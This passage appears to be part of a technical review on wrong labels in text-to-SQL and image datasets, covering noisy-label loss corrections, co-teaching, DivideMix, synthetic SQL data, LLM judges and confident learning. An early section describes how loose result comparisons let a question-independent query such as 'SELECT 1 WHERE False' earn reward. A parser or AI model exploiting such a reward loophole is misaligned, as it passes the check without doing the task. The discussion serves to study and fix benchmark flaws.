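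A reward can also let errors through if it compares query results too loosely. *DualSQL* (2026) notes that the usual comparison for Spider and BIRD ignores duplicate rows and row order. Rai and colleagues found that a comparison of this kind passed all 203 faulty queries that left out a necessary DISTINCT, while a stricter one passed 28.6% of them. A parser trained with the looser comparison gets no extra reward for using DISTINCT in queries that list rows.

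### Questions with no answer rows

If the gold query returns no rows, any other query that returns no rows earns the reward. The ReViSQL group gives the example SELECT 1 WHERE False, which doesn't depend on the question or the database. VeriEQL could show that this query isn't equivalent to the gold query, but the query would still earn a reward of 0.8. The group therefore changed the conditions in such questions until the gold query returned something. Rai and colleagues also excluded questions whose answer was a single 0, the count when no rows match.

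In WikiSQL, a tenth of the gold queries match no rows. On those questions, a parser trained on answers alone gets credit for any condition that also matches no rows, including one on the wrong column or with a misspelled name.

### Are answers cleaner than queries?

WikiSQL's answers are somewhat cleaner than its queries, but they are not an independent source, because they come from running the gold queries. Some query errors, such as a needless MAX over one row, don't change the answer. About 9% of the gold queries are wrong but only about 5% of the answers are, by the SQLova audit's estimate. The other errors carry over into the answers. The gold query for the population of Arendal counts rows and returns 1, so a parser trained on answers must find a query that returns 1 and gets no reward for the correct one.

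The same applies to RLVR on BIRD, where the reference result also comes from the gold query. An answer contains less information than a query, so it hides some of the annotator's mistakes but also some of what the annotator got right. On WikiSQL, training on answers instead of queries lowered the score by less than three points. The drop should be larger on complex databases, where more wrong queries can produce the reference result.

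People can also supply answers without any query. For WikiTableQuestions, another dataset of questions about Wikipedia tables, crowd workers wrote the questions and other workers checked them. Such answers avoid mistakes caused by faulty queries, but they contain others. *TAPAS* attributes 12% of its model's errors on this dataset to ambiguous questions, wrong labels or missing information. When Hwang and colleagues asked crowd workers to answer WikiSQL questions from the tables, 11.7% of the answers were wrong, more than twice the estimated share of wrong answers in WikiSQL itself. A vote could remove many of these errors because several workers are less likely to make the same mistake on the same question, whereas rerunning a faulty query returns the same wrong answer.

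## Can a training method compensate for wrong labels?

Special training methods can recover much of the accuracy lost to wrong labels when researchers add the errors themselves and know their pattern. When the errors are real annotation mistakes, changing the loss function often adds only one to three points of accuracy to a good baseline, while elaborate combinations of techniques can add about 15. All of these methods assume something about the errors. Without such an assumption, no method does much better in the worst case than training as if every label were correct. Nearly all the evidence comes from image classification.

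### Correcting the loss with the noise matrix

A loss function turns a prediction and a label into a number that the model is trained to reduce. The usual one, cross-entropy, is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the recorded label. Loss correction uses the noise matrix to adjust the loss so that, on average, training on faulty labels has the same effect as training on correct ones.

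Suppose a classifier only decides whether a question needs COUNT or no operator. As in the earlier example, annotators record 30% of the COUNT questions as "none" and 5% of the "none" questions as COUNT. If the classifier gives one question an 80% probability of COUNT, the cross-entropy is 0.22 if the recorded label is COUNT and 1.61 if it is "none".

In 2013, Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, derived a corrected loss for two classes. Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, extended it to any number of classes and called it backward correction. It looks for two new losses, c(COUNT) and c(none), that average out to the right loss for each true class:

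0.70 · c(COUNT) + 0.30 · c(none) = 0.22

0.05 · c(COUNT) + 0.95 · c(none) = 1.61

The solution is c(COUNT) = −0.42 and c(none) = 1.72. With more classes, the same step is to multiply the list of ordinary losses by the inverse of the noise matrix.

The negative loss makes up for the COUNT questions that annotators recorded as "none", but it causes trouble because it has no lower limit. The more certain the model becomes of COUNT, the further c(COUNT) falls, so training pushes a network that can memorise its examples to become as certain as possible. The solution also involves dividing by 1 − 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.65. If the error rates were 45% in both classes, the divisor would be 0.10, which would greatly magnify chance variation in the data.

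Forward correction doesn't change the loss function. It multiplies the model's prediction by the noise matrix to get the probability of each recorded label. If the model gives COUNT 80%, the probability that COUNT is recorded is 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 57%, and the probability that "none" is recorded is 43%. If the recorded label is "none", the loss is −ln 0.43 = 0.84 instead of −ln 0.20 = 1.61, so the model is penalized less for a label that the noise often produces.

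Forward correction can undo the damage to ambiguous questions. In the earlier example, 60% of the questions with one wording need COUNT but only 44% of their recorded labels are COUNT, so an ordinary learner answers "none". The forward-corrected loss is lowest when the model gives COUNT 60%, because 0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.44, the recorded share. Natarajan and colleagues show that with two classes, weighting the two kinds of mistake differently has the same effect. Here, the weights lower the threshold for answering COUNT from 50% of the recorded labels to 37.5%.

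Patrini and colleagues tested both corrections on photographs, changing the labels of some classes to a similar class, such as truck to automobile. At the highest error rate, 60% of the labels in the affected classes were wrong. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, from single runs:

| Loss | CIFAR-10, original labels | CIFAR-10, 60% wrong | CIFAR-100, original labels | CIFAR-100, 60% wrong |
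|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 90.1 | 53.6 | 68.5 | 17.1 |
| Backward, true matrix | 90.1 | 74.3 | 68.5 | 36.8 |
| Forward, true matrix | 91.2 | 87.6 | 68.8 | 68.4 |
| Forward, estimated matrix | 90.5 | 77.6 | 68.1 | 15.9 |

With the true matrix, forward correction lost almost no accuracy on CIFAR-100, although most labels in every class were wrong. More data of the same kind could not have achieved this, because it would lack the information the matrix provides, that most images labelled as one class belong to another. Both corrections have theoretical guarantees, so Patrini and colleagues suspect that backward correction did worse for practical reasons, such as the matrix inversion or the altered shape of the loss.

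### Why the matrix is hard to estimate

The last row of the table gives the result when the matrix is unknown. Patrini and colleagues estimated it by first training an ordinary network on the faulty labels. For each class, they found the example that the network assigned to it most confidently, and used the network's probabilities for that example as the class's row in the matrix. If the network gives its most confident COUNT question a 70% probability of COUNT and 30% of "none", the estimated error rate for COUNT is 30%.

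This works only if every class has some examples that clearly belong to it and the network's probabilities match the true frequencies of the recorded labels. A network that has memorised its labels fails the second condition because it gives each recorded label a probability near 1, which makes the labels look clean. On CIFAR-100 the estimate was useless at the 60% rate, possibly because each class has few images.

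Recorded labels alone cannot show whether disagreement comes from labeling errors or ambiguous wording. Suppose 70% of the questions with one wording are labeled COUNT and 30% are labeled "none". All the questions may need COUNT, in which case annotators got 30% wrong, or 30% may need no operator, in which case every label is right. Someone has to check a sample of the questions to find out which.

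A network can memorise wrong labels even when the correction uses the true matrix. Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, point out that for a single example, the forward-corrected loss is lowest when the model predicts the recorded label. In the COUNT example, a question wrongly recorded as "none" has a loss of 0.05 if the model is certain of "none" and 1.20 if it is certain of COUNT. The correction helps only while the network has to treat similar questions alike.

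### Losses that discount disagreement

Other loss functions need no matrix. The simplest is 1 − p, which is equivalent to the mean absolute error. Its values over all K labels add up to K − 1, whatever the model predicts, so under random noise at rate α, the average loss is the loss on the true label multiplied by 1 − αK/(K − 1), plus a constant. The multiplier is positive when α is below the limit for random noise given earlier, so the best model for the noisy labels is also the best for the clean ones.

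In practice, networks learn very slowly with this loss. Zhang and Sabuncu trained one on correctly labelled CIFAR-100 images for 2,000 passes through the data, and its best accuracy was 38.3%. With cross-entropy, the network reached 39.9% after seven passes. They therefore proposed a compromise, generalised cross-entropy:

loss = (1 − p^q) / q, with q between 0 and 1

"Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels" (2018) proposes the loss (1 − p^q)/q, where p is the probability the network gives to an example's recorded label. As q approaches 0, this becomes cross-entropy, and at q = 1 it is 1 − p. The loss multiplies each example's cross-entropy gradient by p^q. At q = 0.7, the setting used in the paper, an example keeps 93% of its gradient if its recorded label has a probability of 90%, but only 4% if that probability is 1%.

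The drawback is that the network also gives correct labels on unusual examples a low probability at first, so it learns less from them. The effect on accuracy varies between experiments. With original CIFAR-100 labels, generalised cross-entropy scored about seven points below cross-entropy in Hu and Ma's *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026), but only 0.4 points below it in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*.

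When Zhang and Sabuncu randomly changed 40% of the CIFAR-100 labels, their new loss function raised accuracy from 48.2% to 61.8%. But when they changed 40% of the labels in some CIFAR-10 classes to the label of a similar class, it lowered accuracy from 80.1% to 76.7%. They suggest that the classes looked so alike that the network became confident in the wrong labels, and the loss function doesn't give less weight to labels the network is confident in.

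### Training on the examples that fit

A stricter approach drops suspect labels altogether. Han, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *Co-teaching*, train two networks with different starting weights. For each batch of, say, 128 images:

1. Each network computes its loss on every image and selects those with the smallest losses.
2. Each network then trains only on the images that the other selected.

Co-teaching trains two networks at once, and each selects the images with the lowest loss in a batch for the other to learn from. The networks keep every image at first, then reduce the share over the first ten passes through the data to one minus the noise rate. At a noise rate of 25%, each would end up keeping 96 of the 128 images in a batch. They exchange selections because a network that trains on its own selection reinforces its own mistakes, while a second network tends to make different ones.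 With half the CIFAR-10 labels wrong at random, co-teaching reached 74.0% test accuracy, compared with 48.9% for ordinary training.

DivideMix, from Li, Socher and Hoi (2020), in *DivideMix*, discards labels but keeps the images. After some ordinary training, it repeats these steps:

1. It fits two overlapping bell curves to the losses of all the training examples, one for low losses and one for high ones. Each example's position gives a probability that its label is correct.
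2. It keeps the labels of examples above a chosen probability and treats the rest as unlabelled. Each of two networks uses the division that the other one produced.
3. It adjusts the labels it kept by blending them with a network's own predictions. For the unlabelled images, it averages the two networks' predictions over several altered versions of each image and uses the result as a label.
4. It trains on blends of pairs of images and their labels.

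Early stopping relies on the same tendency of networks to learn common patterns before exceptions. *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise* (2019) proves that very large networks essentially ignore wrong labels as long as their parameters stay close to their starting values. In practice, though, early stopping did not visibly help the large, deep image networks that Boncoraglio and Zdeborová tested. Liu and colleagues' early-learning regularisation (ELR) lets training continue but adds a term to the loss that keeps the network's predictions close to its earlier ones.

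All these methods treat disagreement between the network and the label as a sign that the label is wrong. This test can also flag correct labels that are rare or hard to learn. If only 20 of 1,000 questions need SUM, a network may learn them late, and a method that drops the 10% of examples with the highest loss could remove them all.

Systematic errors are worse, because selecting low-loss examples can then remove the correct labels. In the earlier example, 80 of 120 similar questions have the same wrong operator. The network learns that operator, so the 40 correct labels have high losses. Dropping them leaves only the 80 wrong labels.

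### From artificial errors to human ones

Most of these methods made their name on artificial errors at high rates. The crowd workers' labels in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (by Wei, Zhu and colleagues) made a more realistic test possible. Three workers labelled each CIFAR-10 training image. A majority vote gives a set with 9% wrong labels. A second set uses a wrong label whenever any of the three workers gave one, which raises the rate to 40%. CIFAR-100N has one worker's label per image, and 40% are wrong. For comparison, Wei and colleagues also produced artificial errors with the same noise matrix. They trained the same type of network with each method, five times:

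| Method | CIFAR-10, human, 9% | CIFAR-10, human, 40% | CIFAR-10, artificial, 40% | CIFAR-100, human, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 87.8 | 77.7 | 86.7 | 55.5 |
| Backward correction | 88.1 | 77.6 | 86.8 | 57.1 |
| Forward correction | 88.2 | 79.8 | 86.9 | 57.0 |
| Generalised cross-entropy | 87.9 | 80.7 | 87.1 | 56.7 |
| Co-teaching | 91.2 | 83.8 | 85.7 | 60.4 |
| ELR | 92.4 | 83.6 | 81.9 | 58.9 |
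| DivideMix | 95.0 | 92.6 | 93.6 | 71.1 |
| Cross-entropy, clean labels | 92.9 | 92.9 | 92.9 | 76.7 |

The gains from loss correction and generalised cross-entropy are much smaller here than in the papers that introduced them. With 9% of the labels wrong, about the rate in WikiSQL, these methods recover at most half a point of the five lost to the errors. Human errors are not the only reason the gains are smaller, since the same methods gain even less on artificial errors with a matching noise matrix. The original experiments also used harsher noise and often started from a weaker baseline. Human errors have their largest effect on the cross-entropy baseline. With 40% of the labels wrong, it scores nine points lower on the workers' mistakes than on artificial ones, probably because the workers mislabelled images that also mislead the network.

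DivideMix is the clear exception, but not all of its advantage comes from handling wrong labels. It trains two networks on blended images and beats cross-entropy by 2.4 points on CIFAR-10 even when every label is correct. A version of ELR with similar additions scores 66.7% on CIFAR-100N, almost eight points more than ELR alone.

More recent loss functions do better than generalised cross-entropy, though how much better depends on the comparison. On CIFAR-100N, one of Hu and Ma's new losses scores 59.8%, ten points above their own cross-entropy baseline of 49.7% but only about four points above the 55.5% that Wei and colleagues got from cross-entropy with the same type of network. *Learning to Forget with Information Divergence Reweighted Objectives for Noisy Labels* (2025) reports 62.2% for another new loss, but this is the best test score at any point in training. Choosing that point requires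 clean test labels, which a developer with only noisy data does not have.

### Pretrained models on naturally noisy data

Clothing1M consists of a million images of clothing in 14 categories, with an estimated 38% of the labels wrong. It also has 50,000 training images with checked labels. Patrini and colleagues in 2016, and Hu and Ma ten years later, both started from a 50-layer network pretrained on ImageNet:

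| Experiment | Training | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Patrini and colleagues | Cross-entropy, a million noisy labels | 68.9 |
| Patrini and colleagues | Backward correction, same labels | 69.1 |
| Patrini and colleagues | Forward correction, same labels | 69.8 |
| Patrini and colleagues | Cross-entropy, 50,000 checked labels only | 75.2 |
| Patrini and colleagues | Forward correction, then the checked labels | 80.4 |
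| Hu and Ma | Cross-entropy, a million noisy labels | 68.0 |
| Hu and Ma | Generalised cross-entropy, same labels | 69.1 |
| Hu and Ma | Best of the losses they list | 70.0 |

A better loss function added at most two points. Training only on the checked labels added more than six, using a twentieth as many images. The noisy labels were still useful, since the best result used both sets. It is unclear how much forward correction contributed to that result, because Patrini and colleagues did not try the same second stage after ordinary training. They also used the checked labels to estimate the noise matrix, so even the 0.9-point gain from forward correction depended on those labels.

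Hu and Ma found a larger gain on WebVision, a set of images collected from the web, where cross-entropy scored 65.5% and one of their losses scored 72.2%. Their WebVision network was not pretrained on ImageNet, so pretraining may explain part of the difference in gains, although the two datasets also have different label errors.

The evidence on pretrained language models is similar. In the earlier experiment on names in news articles, removing every sentence that contained an expert's labeling mistake recovered little of the lost performance, so a method that detects wrong labels perfectly and drops the sentences containing them could do no better on that dataset.

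### What a practitioner would have to know

Each method asks for something different:

| Method | What the user supplies | What has to be true of the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Backward or forward correction | the noise matrix | they depend only on the true class |
| Generalised cross-entropy | q | the network finds wrong labels unlikely |
| Co-teaching | the noise rate | wrong labels have the highest losses |
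| DivideMix | a threshold and several other settings | losses separate right labels from wrong ones |
| Early stopping | a point at which to stop | the network learns them last |

The noise rate is the easiest of these to find, since checking a few hundred random examples by hand is enough. But even the true rate may not be the best setting. On MNIST with 45% of each digit's labels changed to one other digit, co-teaching scored 87.6% when Han and colleagues set the share of dropped images to the noise rate. It scored 97.9% when they dropped 1.25 times as many images, and 69.5% when they dropped 1.5 times as many.

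Estimating a matrix of label confusions takes more checking. An error rate of 30% estimated from 50 questions that truly need COUNT could be off by 13 points in either direction, and there are 30 possible confusions among WikiSQL's six operators. No such matrix can be built for whole SQL queries, because the possible queries do not form a short list of classes. Loss correction could therefore apply to the choice of operator, but not directly to a model that writes the full query.

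Developers can instead choose the settings by trial and error, which can improve results. Hu and Ma gained about three points on one kind of artificial noise by tuning their losses to it, and Natarajan and colleagues also treat the error rates as settings to tune. However, tuning needs held-out examples, which usually have the same kinds of errors as the training data. Random errors do little harm here, but if the errors follow a pattern, tuning favours settings that reproduce it, and a developer who trusts the held-out score could reject a method that worked.

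## Can augmentation or more data repair label errors?

More data can make up for random label errors, but not for errors that follow a pattern, because new data from the same source repeats the pattern. For random errors, the amount of extra data needed can be estimated from theory. Augmentation, which makes extra training examples from existing ones, often copies wrong labels into the new examples. In text-to-SQL, writing a new question to fit an existing query can avoid this. Developers now produce millions of examples this way, though people have checked few of them.

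### The cost of random errors

Random label errors narrow the measured gap between a better and a worse model. In the earlier two-class example, a 10% noise rate shrank a 5-point gap to 4 points, and a 40% rate would shrink it to 1 point. Chance variation in a score falls with the square root of the number of examples, so detecting a gap one fifth the size takes 25 times as many examples.

Random noise at rate ρ multiplies every such gap by 1 − 2ρ, so the data needed grows as 1/(1 − 2ρ)². Diochnos sets out the proof, which goes back to Angluin and Laird. Suppose there are N candidate rules, one of them fully correct, and the learner picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels. With probability at least 1 − δ, its true error rate is below ε once the number of examples reaches

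2 · ln(2N/δ) / [ε² · (1 − 2ρ)²]

| Noise rate | Factor | Examples for N = 1,000, ε = 5%, δ = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 8,500 |
| 10% | 1.6 | 13,200 |
| 20% | 2.8 | 23,500 |
| 40% | 25 | 212,000 |

These totals guarantee the result, but a learner may manage with fewer examples. The factor itself is harder to avoid. It also appears in the sharper bound that *Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise* (2019) uses for infinite families of rules. *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) proves that, in the worst case, both ordinary learners and learners with quantum computers need this much extra data.

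Random errors do less harm when there are more classes, because they are spread over several wrong labels. By the same argument, the factor for WikiSQL's six operators is 1.3 at a 10% noise rate and 3.7 at 40%.

None of this applies to systematic errors. In the earlier example, 80 of 120 similar questions have the same wrong operator. Ten times as much data from the same source would contain about 800 wrong labels among 1,200 such questions, and the learner would become more certain of the wrong answer. More data can even do harm. With three training questions of this type, the correct operator would be in the majority about a quarter of the time, but with 120 it almost never would be.

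### How many clean examples is a noisy one worth?

Khan and Misri varied the amount of data and the label quality together when they fine-tuned Laya. They fitted a curve to its accuracy after training on clean datasets of different sizes, then used the curve to find how many clean rows would give the same accuracy as each noisy run.

| Training set | Accuracy (%) | Clean rows with the same accuracy |
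|---|---|---|
| 1,413 rows, 20% random errors | 79.7 | 481 |
| 2,818 rows, 20% random errors | 83.5 | 1,098 |
| 2,818 rows, 20% errors towards the most confusable option | 79.4 | 455 |

Doubling the noisy data helped when the errors were random. But training on the full noisy set still gave worse results than training on half as many clean rows, which averaged 84.8%. Random errors therefore multiplied the data needed by 2.6 to 2.9, while the theory predicts only 1.6 to 2.0 for questions with three to twelve options. Real networks probably need more data than predicted because they can memorise errors and because some texts are ambiguous.

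When label errors favored the confusable option, a row of the noisy data was worth about a sixth of a clean row. A developer whose data has such errors would do better to verify 500 rows than to collect 2,800 unchecked ones. These figures are rough because each noisy run happened only once and the same language model produced both the training and test rows.

### Three ways to make new examples

Augmentation adds examples without anyone collecting new data, and its effect on a wrong label depends on the method. For example, the WikiSQL question "How many millions of U.S. viewers watched the episode 'Buzzkill'?" has a gold query that counts the viewing figures and returns 1 instead of 13.13. The new examples below are invented.

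| Method | New example | New label |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase the question | "What was the audience for 'Buzzkill', in millions?" | COUNT, still wrong |
| Write a question for the query | "How many viewing figures does the table list for 'Buzzkill'?" | COUNT, now right |
| Mix two examples | 70% this question, 30% one that needs no operator | 70% COUNT, 30% no operator |

Paraphrasing changes the question but keeps the query. If every question gets the same number of paraphrases, the noise rate stays the same, but each isolated error becomes a small group of similar questions with the same wrong label. The paraphrases do not count as new data in the formula above, because their errors are not independent. Paraphrasing can also spread an error to new wordings. The example in the table no longer contains "how many", so a model trained on it learns to use COUNT for a wording unrelated to the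 original confusion.

Writing a new question to match the query can produce a correct pair, because the query defines what the question should ask. But hardly anyone would want to know how many viewing figures a table lists for one episode. A writer who tries to make the question sound natural may ask about the audience instead, which is probably how the crowd worker made the original mistake. The original pair also stays in the dataset unless someone removes it.

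Mixing blends the numerical representations of two examples and blends their labels in the same proportions. This dilutes the wrong label, so training pushes the network less strongly toward certainty in COUNT, but it dilutes correct labels too. If two thirds of the similar questions have the same wrong operator, blending them with each other leaves the wrong operator ahead. Mixing suits a classifier that chooses an operator, but blending 70% of one SQL query with 30% of another does not produce a usable query. DivideMix, the image method described earlier, includes a mixing step, but its results do not isolate the effect of that step.

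### Search-style questions from gold queries

*ColloQL* generates new questions from WikiSQL to build a parser for people who type "player 42" into a search box instead of a full sentence. It fills templates with parts of the gold queries, so the query behind "Who is the player of Australian nationality that wears jersey number 42?" also yields "42 jersey australian nationality player". It shuffles the conditions, moves column names around and replaces phrases such as "bigger than" with symbols.

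Training on the extra questions raised SQLova's logical form accuracy from 54.0% to 86.2% on short questions, but only from 79.5% to 80.6% on WikiSQL's ordinary development questions. The parser learned a style of question it had not seen, and there is little sign that the augmentation repaired labels.

The developers also added sample cells from each table to the parser's input. If the input lists "Derbi" and "Honda" under "Manufacturer", the parser can infer that "BMW" belongs in the same column. With three cells per column, chosen where possible to match words in the question, development accuracy reached 85.2%. On the test set, the final system had 84.9% logical form accuracy and 90.7% execution accuracy without execution-guided decoding. Ma and colleagues' system, with its mined operator rules, was about as accurate on logical form. Most of the gain over SQLova came from the cells, as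 expected, since some WikiSQL questions cannot be answered from the table headings alone.

The system scored 87.0% on the 400 shortened WikiSQL questions, which data scientists and engineers had checked and corrected. Its two main kinds of error were operator errors, which *ColloQL* partly attributes to WikiSQL's labels, and confusion over which column to return. The paper gives no count for either.

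The rewording left some WikiSQL errors in place. For example, the question mentioned earlier that treats a year of acquisition as a quantity changed from "how any were gained as the chan" to "how many gained chan" but kept its COUNT query. A parser that has learned the wrong operators can therefore gain points on this test set.

### Millions of synthetic pairs

Language models have made question generation possible on a much larger scale. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *OmniSQL*, describe SynSQL-2.5M, a set of 2,544,390 examples on 16,583 artificial databases. Language models produced every part of it:

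1. A model expands a table from the web into a database with about ten tables.
2. It writes queries for that database at a chosen level of difficulty. Software removes queries that fail or take too long, and keeps one query of each form.
3. It writes eight questions for each query. Software keeps the one closest in meaning, on average, to the other seven.
4. It answers the chosen question step by step, eight times. Software groups the answers by the result their queries return and keeps one from the largest group.

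Li and colleagues generate questions from queries because one query has many acceptable wordings, while a question has few correct queries. But the fourth step generates a new query from the question, and the model trains on that new query. For the "Buzzkill" query, most of the eight questions in step 3 might ask about the size of the audience, and the software would keep one of those. In step 4, most answers would then look up that figure, which would repair the label. Li and colleagues found that the new queries often fitted the questions better than the originals. This kind of vote fails when most of the answers share a mistake.

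### How clean are the synthetic labels?

Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, rather than people, rate 1,000 examples from SynSQL-2.5M and 1,000 from BIRD as excellent (1), good (0.75), average (0.5) or poor (0.25). For the correctness of the SQL, SynSQL-2.5M averaged 0.883 and BIRD 0.774. These averages don't give an error rate, since 0.883 could mean that nearly half the queries were "good" and the rest "excellent", or that 16% were "poor" and the rest "excellent". BIRD is also a low standard for comparison, because many of its gold queries are wrong.

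Later projects rely on similar checks. In *COAL-SQL* (2026), a model judged that 84.7% of the generated questions expressed their queries faithfully, and a model rated 200 accepted pairs at least as highly as it rated BIRD. Neither result measures the error rate among accepted pairs. *SemanticAgent* (2026) points out that a pair can run without error and look plausible yet break the rules of its subject area, so filters that test only execution and plausibility will accept it.

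*Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (Liu, Wu and Fang, 2026) compared an LLM judge with human reviewers. A company used GPT-4o-mini to approve generated text-to-SQL pairs about telecom customers. On 200 random pairs, Cohen's kappa between the model and the reviewers was 0.42, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. On 234 harder pairs, mostly ones the model had flagged, kappa was 0.04. The model rejected 77% of the correct pairs in this harder group, often because it mistook legitimate codes such as "E" and "z" for invalid grades.

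Stronger judges did much better. Claude Opus 4.7 and the open-weight Qwen3.6-27B scored above 0.9 on the random pairs and about 0.7 on the harder ones. A judge wastes data when it rejects correct pairs and adds label errors when it accepts faulty ones. GPT-5.4-mini rejected only 5% of the correct pairs in the harder group but accepted 36% of the faulty ones.

Experts who reviewed ABISS found about one query in six wrong, which is closer to a measured error rate. But ABISS concentrates on ambiguous and unanswerable questions, so its rate may not apply to ordinary synthetic data.

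### Does volume make up for errors?

Li and colleagues fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder on SynSQL-2.5M together with the Spider and BIRD training sets. The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after, with one answer per question:

| Model size (parameters) | BIRD development set | Average of nine benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 50.9 → 63.9 | 52.8 → 61.2 |
| 14 billion | 61.5 → 64.2 | 59.3 → 62.2 |
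| 32 billion | 64.5 → 64.5 | 60.8 → 63.2 |

The benefit shrank as the starting model improved, and it disappeared on BIRD. One reason may be that Li and colleagues trained only a small set of added parameters in the largest model. Another is that BIRD's faulty labels hide some real improvements.

Li and colleagues also measured the effect of each kind of data on the smallest model. Training on Spider and BIRD alone gave 55.1% on BIRD. Adding step-by-step solutions to those examples raised this to 59.6%, and adding the synthetic set raised it to 63.9%. The synthetic set added 4.3 points, even though it was more than a hundred times as large as the other two sets combined. Li and colleagues attribute part of the 4.5-point gain from the solutions to corrected labels, since a solution can end in a different query from the faulty gold one, but they did not test this separately.

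The synthetic data helped most on unfamiliar material, such as medical records, where accuracy rose from 26.0% to 34.9%. This suggests that it helps mainly by covering more kinds of databases and queries.

Benchmarks may also undervalue models trained on synthetic data. *FALCON* (2026) classified 100 answers that were marked wrong on Spider's test set, all from a small model trained on generated pairs, and found that 33 were acceptable variations. Another 20 added a condition that the question did not ask for. The model could have learned to do this from its synthetic training data, but the count does not show the cause.

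*Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* argues that careful curation matters more than generating data on a large scale. Its main evidence is the experiment described earlier, in which a small verified set beat a larger uncorrected one. But the larger set was BIRD's own training data, which people wrote, so the experiment does not compare verified with synthetic examples. The paper includes OmniSQL only as a finished system, and comparing its result with the paper's own is misleading because OmniSQL was built on a much smaller model and trained with supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning.

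## How are wrong labels found?

Reading every label is the most thorough way to find the wrong ones, but it takes so long that most audits begin with software that flags suspects for people to check. Such software is judged by its precision, the share of flagged examples that are mislabeled, and its recall, the share of all mislabeled examples that it flags. Precision is easy to measure because people only have to check the flagged examples, but measuring recall also requires finding the errors the software missed. Published recall figures for text-to-SQL range from 24.5% to 92.8%, and much of that variation comes from how thoroughly people looked for the missed errors.

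### Confident learning

Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, set out the method behind the audit of ten common test sets. It works with any model that gives a probability for every class:

1. Split the data into, say, five parts. Train a model on four of them and record its probabilities for the fifth. Repeat until every example has probabilities from a model that did not train on it.
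2. For each class, average the probability of that class over the examples with its label. This average is the class's threshold.
3. Fill in a table with a row for each recorded class and a column for each likely true class. An example counts towards a class if its probability for that class reaches the threshold. If it reaches several thresholds, it counts towards the most probable of those classes, and if it reaches none, the table leaves it out.
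4. Scale each row to the number of examples with that label. The cells where the recorded and likely classes differ then add up to the estimated number of errors.
5. Rank the examples by the probability of the recorded class minus the highest probability of any other class. Flag the estimated number of errors, starting with the lowest values.

The first step keeps memorised labels from looking correct.

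Here is an invented example with ten questions, six labelled "none" and four labelled COUNT:

| Question | Recorded operator | Probability of none | Probability of COUNT | Likely true operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | none | 0.95 | 0.05 | none |
| 3, 4 | none | 0.90 | 0.10 | none |
| 5 | none | 0.80 | 0.20 | none |
| 6 | none | 0.30 | 0.70 | COUNT |
| 7 | COUNT | 0.15 | 0.85 | COUNT |
| 8 | COUNT | 0.25 | 0.75 | COUNT |
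| 9 | COUNT | 0.55 | 0.45 | undecided |
| 10 | COUNT | 0.85 | 0.15 | none |

The threshold for "none" is 0.80, the average of the first six probabilities of "none". The threshold for COUNT is 0.55. On question 9, "none" is slightly more probable than the label, at 0.55. This is weak evidence of an error, because the model usually gives "none" a much higher probability when it is the right answer. A method without thresholds, which only compared the label with the most probable class, would have counted question 9 as an error.

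One of the six questions labelled "none" appears to be mislabelled, as does one of the three COUNT questions in the table. Scaling the COUNT row up to four questions gives 1.33 errors, which brings the estimated total to 2.33. The method therefore flags the two questions with the lowest values, question 10 (0.15 − 0.85 = −0.70) and question 6 (−0.40).

The method assumes class-dependent noise. This is reasonable for mistakes such as labelling a missile with the broader class "projectile", which Northcutt and colleagues estimate happened to 645 ImageNet pictures. The assumption is less reasonable when errors depend on the wording of a question.

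### How many flags are right?

In the audit of ten test sets, crowd workers confirmed an average of 51% of the flagged examples as mislabeled. The share ranged from 15% for MNIST's digits to 90% for AudioSet's sound clips, and was 54% for ImageNet. False alarms were often unusual examples, such as a photograph cropped to show only part of an old sewing machine.

The ImageNet audit also allows a rough estimate of recall, the share of all label errors that the software flags. The experts who judged 16% of the unflagged images to be mislabelled also reviewed a sample of flagged images for Northcutt and colleagues, and found errors in 41.4% of them. The software flagged about 11% of the set. In every 1,000 images, it would therefore flag 109, 45 of them correctly, and miss 143 errors among the other 891, which gives a recall of 24%.

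Recall rises to about 40% if errors include only the images that clearly belong to the class the software suggested. The flagged images were still 2.6 times as likely to be mislabeled as the others, so checking them was an efficient use of time.

### Checking a database query

Confident learning needs a short list of classes, and SQL queries do not form one. In an example from Renggli and colleagues, a request to list everyone's names could reasonably return first names only, first and last names in two columns, or full names in one column. A model may give the gold query a low probability only because it gives another correct query a higher one. No general procedure can decide for every pair of queries whether they are equivalent.

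Running a SQL query gives some evidence about whether it is right. One question in BIRD asks how many clients of the Jesenik branch were women. The correct answer is 26, but a model's query spelled the name "jesenik", matched no rows and returned 0. In *SQLENS*, Gong, Lei and colleagues (2025) combine warning signs, such as a condition that matches nothing or a join that uses more tables than necessary, with a language model's comments on the query. They tested it on model-written queries. Many of the same checks would work on gold queries, which are the benchmark's own answers, but a wrong query can also run normally and return a plausible number.

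SAR-Agent, the software that Jin and Zhu used in their audits, looks for such errors by running more queries on the database. OpenAI's o3 model writes a small query to test one aspect of the gold query, runs it and uses the result to choose the next test. It can take up to 30 steps but needed about five per question on BIRD. It then reports whether the question is ambiguous and whether the gold query is right. For example, counting the rows per event in the budget table of one BIRD database would show that an event can have several, so a gold query has to add them up.

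SALUS, from Zhou and colleagues, finds wrong labels by having GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each write a query for the question, then comparing the results with the gold query's. Even a simple vote works fairly well. On 200 random BIRD questions, flagging those where most of the models' results differed from the gold query's gave 70.6% precision and 88.2% recall.

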